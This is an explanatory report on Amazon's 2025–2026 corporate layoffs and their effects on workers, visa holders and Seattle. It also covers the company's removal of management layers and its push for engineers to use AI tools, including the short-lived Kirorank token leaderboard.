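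This makes the British notices hard to interpret. Some may have told employees that their jobs were at risk and opened a consultation, whereas the American email announced a final decision. Amazon has not published its terms country by country.

Laid-off employees in Canada may be entitled to more than Amazon first offers. The law firm Samfiru Tumarkin says non-union Amazon employees in Ontario, Alberta and British Columbia can receive up to 24 months' compensation, which may be far above the provincial minimum. It says the calculation may also have to include bonuses and restricted stock units, which are company shares promised to an employee and delivered over time. The firm was advertising for clients, and 24 months is its upper limit, so most people will probably get less.

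### Finding another job

How many people found another job inside Amazon is unknown. Neither the WARN notices nor the company's total headcount shows it.

Evidence on outside job searches is also thin. The Next Web's *Amazon has cut 57,000 jobs*, which draws on a CNBC report, says searches that once took about four months now take 12 or even 18. The longer figures cannot describe completed searches by people cut in January, who had been looking for at most ten months by early December. The 18-month figure must come from earlier layoffs or the wider technology job market, since even people cut in October 2025 had been looking for only about 13 months. The article does not explain how that figure was measured.

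Laid-off employees had good reason to expect slow job searches, though. Software developers made up the largest group in both big rounds in Washington state, which meant many people with similar experience were applying for the same jobs. Other technology companies were also cutting staff. Fu reported in January, in *Amazon laid-off workers face stagnant job market in Seattle*, that local unemployment was rising and that many former Amazon employees expected a long and competitive search.

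Individual accounts vary widely. Briefly's *6 laid-off Amazon workers share how they got the bad news*, a summary of Business Insider interviews about the October 2025 round, describes a single parent who had moved to Seattle that June because Amazon required office attendance, and who lost the job a few months later. An AWS engineer cut in January called it a blessing in disguise, according to The Next Web, citing the office attendance rules and the pressure to use AI. A program manager who left in May after almost two years wrote on Reddit that they felt "honestly relieved". People who talk to reporters or post online are not a representative sample, so these accounts don't show how common each experience was.

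### Workers on visas

Many foreign technology workers in the United States hold an H-1B visa, which requires a sponsoring employer, so losing a job can also mean losing the right to stay in the country. After a layoff, they have a grace period of up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change to another immigration status or leave. The period is shorter if their authorized stay ends sooner.

According to the immigration services company Alma (2026), visa holders' 60 days start when their employment ends, although news reports often give the impression that they start with the layoff email. Business Today (2026), for example, described an "immediate countdown". Galetti wrote in an email that employment would continue until the end of the notification period. If Alma is right, someone who received notice on 28 January and left on 28 April would have had until about 27 June, or 150 days in all.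 The paid notification period is therefore especially valuable to visa holders, but they would need legal advice before relying on this reading.

Some people try to stay longer by switching to a B-2 visitor visa, which can give them up to six more months. Immigration specialists told Business Today that switching was becoming harder.

It is unclear how many of the people Amazon cut held such visas. The public filings list job titles and locations but not immigration status. PPC Land reported that some employees alleged visa-related bias in the January round. Testing that allegation would require comparing the people Amazon cut with those it kept in the same teams and jobs.

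### The Seattle area

Amazon cut more than 3,200 office jobs in the city of Seattle in the two big rounds. It cut about 1,800 of them in October 2025, including about 361 in a single building, Doppler, according to Axios' *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025). In January 2026, it cut more than 1,400 in Seattle and over 600 in neighboring Bellevue.

The later cuts were much smaller but affected both junior and senior staff. Schlosser (2026) reported in *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs in Washington* that the 49 people cut in one Bellevue building ranged from entry-level software engineers to a vice president in the legal department. The Daily Chronicle reported that 67 of the 95 Washington jobs in the November notice were in Seattle offices.

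Amazon accounts for a large share of Washington's technology layoffs. The workforce data company Revelio Labs estimated that more than 11,000 technology workers in the state lost their jobs between May 2025 and April 2026, more than in any other state except California (Nickelsburg, 2026, *Washington state tech layoffs are second highest in the country*). The 4,501 Washington jobs Amazon cut in its two big rounds would be about 40% of that number, or somewhat less if Revelio didn't count the legal, tax and advertising sales jobs among them.

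The Seattle area's economy was already weak. It lost 12,900 jobs in 2025, its first annual loss since 2009, according to the Puget Sound Regional Council, a planning body. Amazon's big rounds probably explain little of this, because most people who received notice in October 2025 stayed on the payroll until late January, so their departures would appear mainly in the 2026 figures. Other local employers were also cutting jobs. Microsoft laid off more than 3,200 people in Washington in 2025, and T-Mobile announced nearly 400 cuts in the state in the same week as Amazon's January filing.

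The cuts could take customers from shops and restaurants near Amazon's Seattle offices, where corporate employees have been required to work five days a week since the start of 2025. Jon Scholes, president of the Downtown Seattle Association, told GeekWire that a change of this size "has ripple effects on the community" and noted that technology companies had supported the city's growth and tax revenue for about 20 years. The cuts could also leave more offices empty in a city that already had record vacancy rates. These were expectations, and nobody quoted in the coverage estimated the lost sales or taxes.

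The layoffs also became part of a debate about state taxes. Mark Harmsworth of the Washington Policy Center, a free-market think tank, blamed AI and normal downsizing for the region's technology layoffs. In remarks published by Dailyfly, he predicted more small cuts during the year and larger ones if the state pursued new taxes on employment and income. Amazon later made several small cuts but did not attribute them to taxes.

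### The open letter on AI

The best-documented collective response came from Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a group of employees that campaigns on the company's environmental record. Its letter to Jassy and his senior leadership team was already circulating when Amazon announced the January cuts, so it was not originally a response to them. Because the letter cites news from August 2025, it must have been written between then and January.

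Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *AI Open Letter* objects to an "all-costs-justified, warp-speed approach to AI development". The signers argue that this approach will damage democracy, jobs and the climate. They say Amazon's annual emissions have grown roughly 35% since 2019, despite its promise to reach net zero by 2040, and that new data centers will move the company further from that goal. They also criticize Amazon's work with military, immigration and surveillance agencies.

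The signers write that Amazon is forcing them to use AI while investing in a future in which it can discard them more easily. They say the company has raised output targets, shortened deadlines and ordered them to build AI tools for wasteful purposes, while investing little in their careers. They also say warehouse and delivery staff have suffered most from faster work, surveillance and injuries.

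The signers base part of this on Jassy's June 2025 memo but leave out his uncertainty about the net effect. They have direct experience of the daily work they complain about, but they give no data on how many teams face the same demands. In the letter's passage on jobs, they do not claim that AI had already replaced the people Amazon cut.

The group wants employees to have more say in how Amazon uses AI, including, according to GeekWire, how or even whether it carries out AI-related layoffs and hiring freezes. Such a rule would be hard to apply while Amazon denies that AI is behind its cuts, because the two sides would first have to agree on which layoffs were related to AI. GeekWire's article includes no reply from Amazon to the demand, and Galetti did not offer employees a role in these decisions in her January message.

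More than 1,200 Amazon employees had signed by late January. The group's website also lists over 4,000 supporters from outside the company. Even if every employee who signed worked in an office, they would make up only about a third of 1% of the corporate workforce. But publicly criticizing an employer during layoffs is risky, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many employees agreed.

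### Morale and the wider response

The same group said in January that the layoffs had damaged morale, and quoted anonymous employees who no longer saw a long-term future at Amazon. It is a campaigning organization and chose whom to quote, but employees gave news organizations broadly similar accounts. Shopifreaks' *Business Insider interviewed 12 Amazon employees* (2026) summarizes interviews published in April with current and former staff, in which layoffs were the change that affected them most. Those who remained described anxiety and stricter performance reviews. Their views of AI were more mixed, and one engineer could no longer imagine working without it.

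Employees also told CNBC that their workloads had risen and their work-life balance had worsened as fewer people covered the same work, according to The Next Web. Neither set of interviews is a survey, and twelve people cannot represent a workforce of more than 300,000, but the interviews do show problems that a count of job cuts misses.

American employees have little legal recourse if they suspect they were replaced by AI. The Next Web contrasts the United States with China, where courts have ruled that replacing a worker with AI is not a lawful reason for dismissal. Even under such a rule, a former Amazon employee would have to show that AI was the reason, and Jassy publicly attributed the October 2025 cuts to culture.

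## How does Amazon remove layers of management?

Between late 2024 and March 2025, Amazon reduced its share of managers mainly by merging teams and moving some managers to lower positions. From October 2025 it also described its large job cuts as a way to remove layers, the levels of management between Jassy and individual contributors (employees who manage nobody). Management writers call this delayering. Amazon says it met its first target but has not published the ratio it reached, so outsiders can't tell how flat the company now is.

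### The memo of September 2024

Jassy set the target in a message to staff nine months before his memo on AI. He wrote that Amazon had grown its teams so quickly that it had "understandably added a lot of managers", and more layers with them. As a result, employees were holding meetings to prepare for the meetings that prepared for a decision. More managers felt they had to review a topic before it moved forward, and people in charge of a project were less inclined to make recommendations because they expected someone higher up to decide.

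He thought much of this review was unnecessary because Amazon could easily reverse most of its decisions, which it calls "two-way doors". Several rounds of approval can do more harm than a mistake that is easy to undo.

Jassy asked each organization led by a member of his senior team to increase its ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He expected this to flatten the company and move decisions closer to the employees who deal with customers. He announced the five-day office rule in the same message.

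Jassy also set up a "Bureaucracy Mailbox", an email address where employees could report needless rules and processes, and promised to read the messages himself. By April 2025, it had received almost 1,000 replies and Amazon had made more than 375 changes, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune asked Amazon what the changes were but had received no answer by publication. Jassy told a conference for sellers that by September the mailbox had received more than 1,500 reports and Amazon had changed about 455 processes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

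Amazon therefore made about 80 more changes in response to the last 500 or so reports, a much lower rate than before. Employees may have reported the easiest problems first, or Amazon may still have been working through the later reports. A change to a trivial form also counts the same as a change to a major approval process, so the totals are a poor measure of how much time employees saved.

Amazon was already cutting managers in some areas before the memo. In May 2024 it laid off more than 100 customer service managers, mainly in the United States and India, partly to bring the department's leaders closer to customers (Fortune (2024)). The managers who were laid off held jobs at Levels 5 and 6 on Amazon's job grade scale, which the article describes as middle management.

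### What a 15% higher ratio requires

If the number of individual contributors stays the same, raising their ratio to managers by 15% means cutting the number of managers by about 13%, not 15%. The number of managers falls to 1/1.15, or about 87%, of what it was.

An organization with 800 individual contributors and 100 managers, for example, has a ratio of 8 to 1. To reach the target of 9.2 to 1, it could lay off 13 managers. It could also move 12 managers into jobs where they manage nobody, which takes slightly fewer people because each move both removes a manager and adds an individual contributor. Or it could keep every manager and hire 120 more individual contributors. A company can therefore meet the target without dismissing anyone, and even while growing.

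The investment bank Morgan Stanley applied this arithmetic to the whole company in October 2024. According to Entrepreneur, the bank estimated that Amazon had 105,770 managers and could let 13,834 of them go by early 2025. It assumed that managers made up 7% of the workforce, which implies about 1.5 million people, so the estimate must have included warehouses as well as offices.

The number of office managers is unknown. If one in eight of the roughly 350,000 corporate employees managed other people, Amazon would have had about 44,000 office managers, and a 13% reduction would have affected about 5,700 of them. This hypothetical example shows how far Morgan Stanley's figure could overstate the effect on offices.

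### How many layers wider spans remove

A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to that manager. Wider spans reduce the number of managers and the number of levels, though not at the same rate. The table shows a simplified organization of 4,096 individual contributors in which every manager has the same span.

| Span of control | Levels of management | Managers | Individual contributors per manager |
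|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1,365 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 585 | 7 |
| 16 | 3 | 273 | 15 |

With a span of 8, for example, the 4,096 employees need 512 managers. Those managers report to 64 others, who report to 8, who report to one person at the top. Widening the span to 16 eliminates more than half of the managers but only one of the four levels of management.

Jassy's 15% target would have a much smaller effect. With a starting span of eight, it would reduce the 585 managers to about 509, each with about nine direct reports. The organization would still need four levels of managers, because three levels with a span of nine can cover only 729 individual contributors. A 15% change is therefore too small to remove a layer from an evenly built organization, although Jassy wrote that having fewer managers "will remove layers".

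Real organizations are uneven, so the result depends on which managers Amazon removes. Suppose a director has three managers, each with three engineers. If those managers become engineers, the director has twelve direct reports and the team loses a level. If Amazon focused on small teams like these, it could have removed many layers while changing the overall ratio only modestly. Even if Amazon published an average ratio, it would not show whether the company had done this.

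### How Amazon met the target

Jassy announced in early March 2025 that Amazon had passed its 15% target ahead of schedule (Burleigh (2025), in *Amazon CEO says he’s cutting middle managers*). Amazon confirmed later that month that it had reached the goal, and said there were "a number of ways to achieve that increase without eliminating roles". It had combined teams and moved some managers down a level (Shibu (2025), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy Says the ‘Way to Get Ahead’ at Amazon*). Amazon laid off dozens of people in communications and sustainability in January 2025, but the mass layoffs suggested by Morgan Stanley's estimate did not follow at that point.

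The company's statement did not give the old or new ratio, the number of managers who had moved down, or what happened to their pay. Moving a manager to a lower grade does not by itself change the ratio, because a manager who keeps a team still counts as a manager. The move helps meet the target only if the manager gives up the team.

Jassy also tried to change what employees thought would earn them a promotion. He told staff at a meeting that the way to get ahead was "not to go accumulate a giant team and fiefdom", according to a recording that Business Insider obtained and Shibu quotes. He said that the best leaders got the most done with the fewest people, and that some of the most successful AWS products had started with teams of about a dozen. If managers believe that a large staff brings status and promotion, they have a reason to hire more people and put new managers over them, and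 the layers will return after each reorganization.

This advice is in some tension with the target, because a manager with a small team lowers the ratio. The two are compatible if Amazon wants many small product teams that share a manager, or managers who have many direct reports but no chain of managers below them.

Amazon had met its target, but at the same meeting Jassy committed the company to reducing the number of middle managers further. After the October 2025 cuts, he argued that fast growth leaves a company with "a lot more layers", in remarks reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Galetti said removing layers was one purpose of both big rounds of cuts. In Amazon's October message, she added that the earlier work had already made teams faster and given many employees a stronger sense of ownership, but she gave no measurements of either.

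### The job titles of those cut

Washington state requires employers' layoff notices to list the job titles of the people affected, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies*. These notices allow a partial check on whether Amazon really cut managers, since they cover only its home state.

Of the 2,303 people Amazon cut in Washington in October 2025, more than 600 (about 26%) were software development engineers and more than 500 (about 22%) had manager-level titles (GeekWire). Recruiting, human resources, marketing, advertising and legal staff also lost jobs.

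If all 500 managed other people, Amazon cut about 3.6 other employees for each manager. The October cuts would then have raised the ratio of individual contributors to managers in Amazon's Washington offices, making them flatter, as long as the ratio was above 3.6 beforehand. That seems likely in a company of this kind.

But many people with "manager" in their title manage a product, a project or a customer account and have no staff. If half of the 500 were in such jobs, Amazon cut about eight individual contributors for each manager who had staff. That is close to the ratio in many organizations, and cuts in that proportion would have shrunk the company without making it flatter.

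GeekWire found a significant number of "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles in software and product teams among the 2,198 people listed in Amazon's January 2026 layoff notice, but did not publish a count. It concluded that Amazon was removing layers of oversight as well as individual contributors.

CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* lists the job titles in more detail. They include senior managers of software development, data engineering and applied science, and directors of finance, research science and design. These people very probably led teams. The titles also include customer success managers, risk managers, product managers and technical program managers, many of whom probably did not lead teams.

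The Washington notice for 57 jobs in mid-2026 was similarly mixed. It listed directors and senior managers, but also 16 software engineers, along with product managers, investigation specialists and risk managers (GeekWire).

The notices partly support Amazon's account. Enough senior managers lost their jobs for reporters to notice. But engineers were the largest group in both big rounds, and removing layers does not explain why Amazon cut people who managed nobody, so it must have had other reasons for those cuts, whether AI, cost or cancelled projects. A firmer test would compare managers' share of the job cuts with their share of the whole office workforce, but Amazon does not publish the second figure.

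### Why companies flatten

Amazon's current push to remove management layers came later than those of most other large technology companies. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Meta was the first of the largest companies to reduce its layers, in early 2023, and most of the others followed that year, leaving managers with more direct reports. Amazon also made large cuts in 2023, so the newsletter thought it unlikely that the company had missed the trend. If Amazon did remove layers then, it either removed too few or added new ones afterwards.

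The practice has spread well beyond technology. Burleigh writes that the drug company Bayer asked its nearly 100,000 employees to organize much of their own work to help save $2.15 billion. In a survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, about 41% of employees said their companies had trimmed management layers in the previous year (Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*). These examples show that flattening is popular with executives, but they don't show that it works.

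Speed is the main argument for removing layers. In the simplified organization above, a proposal that needs approval from every level passes through six managers if each has 4 direct reports, and three if each has 16. If each manager takes two working days to respond, the wait falls from twelve working days to six. The benefit is smaller if most decisions never go to the top, or if managers with 16 direct reports take longer to answer each one. Jassy's complaint about meetings before meetings suggests that Amazon's delays came from how it reviewed work as well as from the number of levels, and a company can change how it reviews work without removing anyone.

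Flattening can also save money. Shibu cites an average salary of about $134,000 for an Amazon manager, based on data from the job site Indeed. If the 13,834 managers in Morgan Stanley's estimate had all left, Amazon would have saved roughly $1.9 billion a year in salaries. It saved much less in early 2025 because it mostly kept the managers and gave them different jobs. Layoffs save more, which is one reason to be cautious about treating the later layoffs as simply a continuation of the earlier work.

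### Whether decisions move down

Jassy's central promise is that people doing the detailed work will make more of the decisions. Research on large American companies gives mixed support for this. In *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied job descriptions, reporting lines and pay at more than 300 large US companies in the 1980s and 1990s. They found that more managers had come to report directly to the chief executive, and that there were fewer levels between the chief executive and division heads. They interpreted this as delegation, partly because the division heads who moved closer to the top also received higher pay and stronger long-term incentives.

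Wulf later changed her view. In *The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised* (2012), she used the same kind of data, along with interviews and records of how executives spent their time, to argue that flattening can leave more control at the top. A chief executive who removes the managers in between gets closer to the divisions and can intervene in them more easily.

This work examines the top of the hierarchy, but Amazon mainly targeted middle managers, so the findings do not settle what happened there. They do show that a flatter organization chart is poor evidence of delegation. To find out whether power moved down at Amazon, one would need to know who approved budgets, product launches and hiring before and after the change. Galetti wrote in an October 2025 message that many employees felt more ownership, which is relevant, but she is the executive responsible for the program.

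### The cost to managers and their teams

The remaining managers each have more people to manage. A manager who meets each direct report for half an hour a week spends four hours in these meetings with a team of eight, and eight hours with a team of sixteen. Performance reviews, hiring and disputes also take more time as the team grows. According to Shibu, the consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 10,000 managers and found that more than a third felt unprepared to manage people, and that administrative tasks took up nearly 40% of their time. A company could free up time for larger teams by cutting administrative work first. If it enlarges teams without doing so, managers will probably give each person less attention.

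Junior employees are likely to lose the most from that, because they need more help to learn the job and are less able to judge when a decision is safe to make alone. Experienced engineers may gain from having fewer people review their work. The target is the same regardless of employees' experience, although Jassy let each organization decide how to reach it.

There is some anecdotal evidence of strain at Amazon. One of the customer service managers cut in May 2024 told Fortune that the company had kept adding work until days lasted 12 to 16 hours. This is one person's account of one department, given shortly after losing the job and before Amazon set the 15% target.

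Fewer management jobs also mean fewer traditional promotions. Bloomberg reported that Amazon employees feared lean years as old career paths closed, according to a summary by TipRanks. Amazon replied that the change affected "a relatively small subset of employees" and that its internal surveys showed strong morale. The first claim is plausible if it refers only to managers who lost their teams, but the change also affects the much larger group of employees who hoped to become managers.

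Some employees may not mind having fewer management jobs to move into. Burleigh cites a 2025 survey by the recruitment company Robert Walters in which 52% of Generation Z workers did not want to be middle managers, and 72% preferred to advance without supervising others. The survey was not specific to Amazon, and employees can advance without managing a team only if the company offers enough senior jobs for individual contributors. According to the Washington notices, Amazon also cut senior and principal-level employees in January 2026, which is discouraging for those who want to advance this way.

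## How does Amazon push its employees to use AI?

Amazon says it has no central rule requiring teams to use AI. But it sets targets for how many of its software developers use AI, tracks their use and gives managers some of the results. In May 2026 it closed an internal ranking that had led some employees to run AI on pointless tasks. In October its engineering leaders told staff to adopt AI, but not just to raise their usage figures. Most of the evidence is about engineers rather than other office staff.

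### The tools

Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, appears in almost every account of the push. Two other tools appear in an internal document from Amazon's Stores division that Business Insider reported on in April 2026. People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates* summarizes that report. AI Teammate goes through a team's chats, documents and work tickets to automate tasks, and Pippin turns an idea into a technical design. More than 700 teams were using tools such as AI Teammate.

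Employees can also create AI agents with an in-house program called MeshClaw. These agents can start code releases, sort email and work in apps such as Slack, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*.

Amazon encourages employees to use its in-house AI tools and certain approved ones made by other companies, according to *Amazon Tracking Employee Usage of AI*, a repost of a press report from early 2026. A spokesperson told Business Insider that Amazon does not centrally mandate specific AI tools and wants teams to adopt what works best for them. This freedom has led engineers in Stores to complain about complicated setup and about tools that duplicated one another, a problem some at Amazon call "AI sprawl".

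### Targets and tracking

Amazon wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. The target is easy to meet, since using a tool once presumably counts for the whole week.

Amazon's Stores division goes further and wants 80% of its engineering teams to become "AI-native", which means building AI into the whole process of making software instead of using it for occasional tasks. About 60% had done so by February 2026, so Stores, which has roughly 2,100 teams, would need about 420 more to reach its goal. It also expects most teams to release software three times as fast, and at least 25 teams, or just over 1%, to raise their output tenfold. Jassy's senior leadership group follows the progress.

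| What Amazon measures | Who it covers | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly use of AI tools | Developers | More than 80% of them |
| AI-native practices | Engineering teams in Stores | 80% of teams |
| Speed of software releases | Most engineering teams in Stores | Three times as fast |
| Output | At least 25 teams in Stores | Ten times as much |

Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) lists the figures that Stores collects, including monthly users, weekly deployments per engineer (a deployment puts new code into use) and net promoter scores, which reflect how willing people are to recommend a tool. Stores also counts "Value Deriving Events", which occur when an engineer generates something with an AI tool or gives feedback on it. Despite the name, this seems to measure activity, because generating a useless draft would still count.

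Managers can see some of this data in an internal system called Clarity. Two people with knowledge of the tracking said it shows AI use by team and, for at least some managers, which tools people use. Clarity also tracks office attendance, which is compulsory, so employees might reasonably assume that AI use is compulsory too. Amazon said it wants to understand how employees adopt new technology so that it can support them.

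People Matters reports that engineers in Stores complained about the program's central mandates, its unclear measures of success and the work of reporting their own progress. Stores responded by giving teams more choice over tools and methods, planning a central learning platform and replacing the manual reports with automatic tracking. Automatic tracking saves engineers time, but it probably also gives managers a fuller record of what each team does.

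### Policy and employees' accounts

Amazon has repeatedly denied that AI use counts toward an employee's performance rating. In *Amazon Workers Say Pressure Leads to Needless AI Use*, it told PYMNTS that it tracks tokens to understand cost and efficiency. Tokens are the small units of text by which companies measure and charge for AI model use. Amazon said it does not encourage token use as a measure of a developer's performance.

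Several employees told the Financial Times that they believed managers were watching the statistics anyway, according to Tom's Hardware, and one spoke of "so much pressure to use these tools". Another employee told the technology news site 404 Media that management had criticized them for not using AI enough. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) adds that this happened during a performance review.

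That last account is the most specific because it describes something a manager did, not only what an employee feared, but it comes from one anonymous person. It could be true without contradicting Amazon's policy, since a manager can bring up AI use in a review even if it doesn't count toward the official rating. Managers whose teams have adoption targets have a reason to do so.

Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon changed its reviews in January 2026 to ask employees for a list of their accomplishments. Even without a question about AI, the list could favor heavy users of AI if the tools help them finish more work. It would put them at a disadvantage if the tools slow them down.

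The combination of tracking and layoffs probably puts more pressure on many employees to use AI than any single rule does. Jassy told employees to learn AI in the same June 2025 memo in which he forecast a smaller workforce. Signers of the open letter on AI later complained that Amazon was forcing them to use it.

### The Kirorank leaderboard

Kirorank was an internal dashboard that ranked employees by their activity on Kiro. The more tokens an employee's AI tools used, the higher that employee ranked. High scorers earned badges that appeared next to their names in PhoneTool, the company directory. *When the Agent Games Your Metric* (Seven, 2026) compares the badges to video game achievements.

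Some employees raised their scores without doing more work by setting AI agents to run needless tasks in loops, through Kiro or MeshClaw, or by automating prompts unrelated to their jobs. This is a form of tokenmaxxing, which means using AI heavily to score well on measures of use, whether or not the work benefits. The employee whose review had included criticism for using too little AI cheated this way, and told 404 Media that maximizing the throughput was "the most fun I've had at work". It is unclear how many others did the same.

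The Financial Times reported the practice on 12 May 2026. Later that month Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Amazon then shut down the dashboard, an employee-built leaderboard called KiroRank. Seven gives 29 May as the date, while *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) places the ranking in June. Late May is the better date, since *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (Shopifreaks, 2026) had already reported the closure on 29 May.

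Amazon and its employees also gave different reasons for the closure. Amazon said in an internal announcement that the dashboard and badges were meant to make employees aware of what AI could do, and had met that goal because use was now widespread. Several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and wasted money. Treadwell's remarks partly support them. He said that people had built the dashboard with "good intentions" but that it had created extra costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. The two explanations are compatible, because once AI use was widespread, the ranking would bring little further benefit to justify its costs.

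An Amazon spokesperson told 404 Media, in remarks that Mediaweek reprinted, that a group of employees had recently created Kirorank and never intended it to promote AI use for its own sake. Tech Newsday reported that the spokesperson called it a beta version and "not a formal or approved tool". If so, senior management did not design the ranking. But employees across the company could see it, and it awarded badges in the official directory, so many had little reason to think it was a private experiment.

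Other companies had this problem too. An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics that ranked about 85,000 workers. Roytburg (2026) reports in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* that those workers used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Fortune (2026), and later capped what employees could spend on tokens.

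### Why the ranking stopped measuring useful work

Kirorank is a clear case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Token counts are some indication of how much people use AI for work until a ranking encourages them to compete, which gives more of them a reason to run the tools unnecessarily.

Ranking engineers by token use rewards waste and penalizes efficiency. Suppose two engineers each use 2 million tokens a day on the same amount of real work. One then sets an agent to repeat a pointless task overnight, which uses another 18 million. That engineer now has ten times the other's score, and Amazon pays for ten times as much computing. A third engineer who finds a way to do the same work with 1 million tokens comes last, despite costing Amazon the least.

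Engineers could cheat on older measures too, such as lines of code, but AI agents make it much easier. Doug Seven, a former general manager of Amazon's AI coding assistants CodeWhisperer and Q Developer, points out that a programmer who pads a line count still has to write the lines and eventually gets tired, while an agent can run all night. He also argues that the employee who cheated after a critical review was doing what they thought the company wanted. He thinks Amazon should blame the target and the career pressure behind it, not the employees.

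Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that most people will not change how they work without an incentive to try something new. But he thought Amazon's arrangement didn't sound "very healthy", because people will use more of a resource if they expect that to help them succeed. An incentive that helps get people to try a tool can become harmful once they know how to use it, which would explain why a company might start a leaderboard and then regret it within months.

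Amazon knew beforehand that turning a measure into a target can distort it. A post on the AWS developer blog had criticized organizations for chasing simple measures such as lines of code. The Stores document named this problem, Goodhart's law, but also told managers to "set clear adoption and engagement targets". Collecting several measures at once, including how employees felt about the tools, was meant to limit the distortion.

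The weekly target that remained after Kirorank ended is less open to abuse than a ranking by tokens, which has no upper limit. A developer who has used AI once in a week gains nothing toward the target by using it again. But meeting the target is almost no evidence that the AI helped.

Amazon has also adopted a measure called "normalized deployments". Tilo describes it as tracking engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, and Seven adds that the code has to ship. This makes it harder to fake than a token count, but an engineer could still inflate it by splitting one change into several small releases. Seven considers it an improvement but only a first guess. He would also count how often new code fails or needs rewriting soon afterwards, and look at what changed for customers.

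### The guideline of October 2026

On 27 October 2026 Amazon published *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo to its software engineers and their managers. Terk Terkowitz, a vice president and distinguished engineer in Stores, wrote the introduction. The memo explains the choices that distinguished and senior principal engineers from across the company made when they revised the role guideline for software development engineers, which sets out what Amazon expects of people in that job.

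The engineering leaders first decided how much to write about AI. Amazon had kept specific technologies out of the guideline for two decades, even as cloud computing changed engineers' work. The leaders thought AI was changing that work faster and more deeply, and they were certain it would be "at the center of software engineering practice". But they expected any definition of good practice with AI to look out of date within a year, and an outdated definition could hold engineers back. So they based the guideline on an engineer's effect on customers, the business and the team, a standard they did not expect to change.

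In the memo, Amazon still told engineers to learn AI and apply it to their daily work as soon as possible if they had not yet started, and warned that people who did not learn risked being left behind. It expected more of technical leaders and managers. According to Sina's *重磅｜亚马逊更新工程师标准，AI领导力也要升级* (2026), which discusses the memo in Chinese, these leaders should have used AI tools themselves on production work and be able to describe one task where AI helped, one where it did not, and how they could tell. This is the clearest instruction to use AI that Amazon has published for any group of staff.

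The memo favors judging engineers by long-term results, but these arrive late and are hard to separate from other influences. Amazon had therefore sometimes used token counts, tool adoption, code changes and code reviews instead. The memo calls these measures "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. It adds that using them as targets could do harm, because tokenmaxxing conflicts with Amazon's principle of frugality and counting lines of code conflicts with its principle of "invent and simplify".

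But they still considered it appropriate to use the figures "with care and judgement" when thinking about one's career or an organization's performance. They wrote that AI use still correlates well with the results that matter, because the teams that have embraced AI the most, which Amazon calls frontier teams, are becoming more productive, and people who neither adopt AI nor increase their output are "falling behind".

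This correlation does not establish that AI use caused the better results, because strong teams may take up new tools sooner. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026) notes that Amazon gave no figures for its frontier teams' gains. The second reason is also partly circular if Amazon uses counts of code changes, which the memo lists among the flawed measures, to judge who is falling behind.

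The memo hints at another possible explanation, which is how teams are organized. Amazon found that engineers who work closely with the product and the business tend to get more from AI. Many engineers have moved further from both as the company has grown, and Amazon wants to reverse this. *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native* (Liguori, 2026) similarly linked the stronger gains in a trial with 50 Amazon teams to deliberate changes in how the teams worked. If organization matters this much, a team could double its use of AI and see little benefit.

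Terkowitz uses the term "Renaissance Developer" for the kind of engineer Amazon wants, one who combines AI tools with human judgment and knowledge of a field. The term comes from Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, who told Computer Weekly and other media that the idea is "actually not about AI" but about how developers adjust when new tools take over some of their tasks. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) similarly interprets the new guideline as putting results for customers above how much AI an engineer uses.

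### Whether its instructions conflict

Two pieces of advice in the memo seem to conflict. According to the memo, engineers whose work does not benefit from current AI tools should treat this as "a finding, not a failing". *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the steps that follow: document the reasons, share them with peers, take them to a manager and look for solutions. But managers should look at the 10th percentile of AI adoption to understand why the teams there are not using AI effectively. An engineer who reports that the tools do not help may therefore be in the group that managers are watching.

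Amazon's reasoning is defensible. Low use may mean that the tools don't suit the work, that nobody has trained the team or that its members haven't tried them, and managers have to ask to find out which. Managers are also most likely to find good evidence of what AI cannot yet do in the lowest tenth. The memo also tells managers to look at the 90th percentile and check whether heavy use is producing matching gains. Heavy users, who earned badges under Kirorank, may now have to explain their use.

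Mark Neely, an adviser on technology and AI governance, accepts that somebody has to monitor low AI use, but he is concerned about what employees will feel safe reporting. In *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (2026), he writes that "negative findings are welcomed, and opt-outs are counted", and that engineers will decide which of these affects their careers. If they conclude that low adoption is dangerous, he argues, they will share their doubts in private, and senior managers will see mostly success stories. He also asks whether the person reading the data can tell resistance from information.

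Using percentiles adds to the difficulty because a tenth of teams will always be in the lowest tenth, however much AI use grows. Among the 2,100 engineering teams in Stores, that would be about 210 teams, even if all of them used AI daily. Some teams will always face questions for using less AI than others, including teams that use as much as their work needs. With a fixed minimum, a team would at least know when it had met the requirement.

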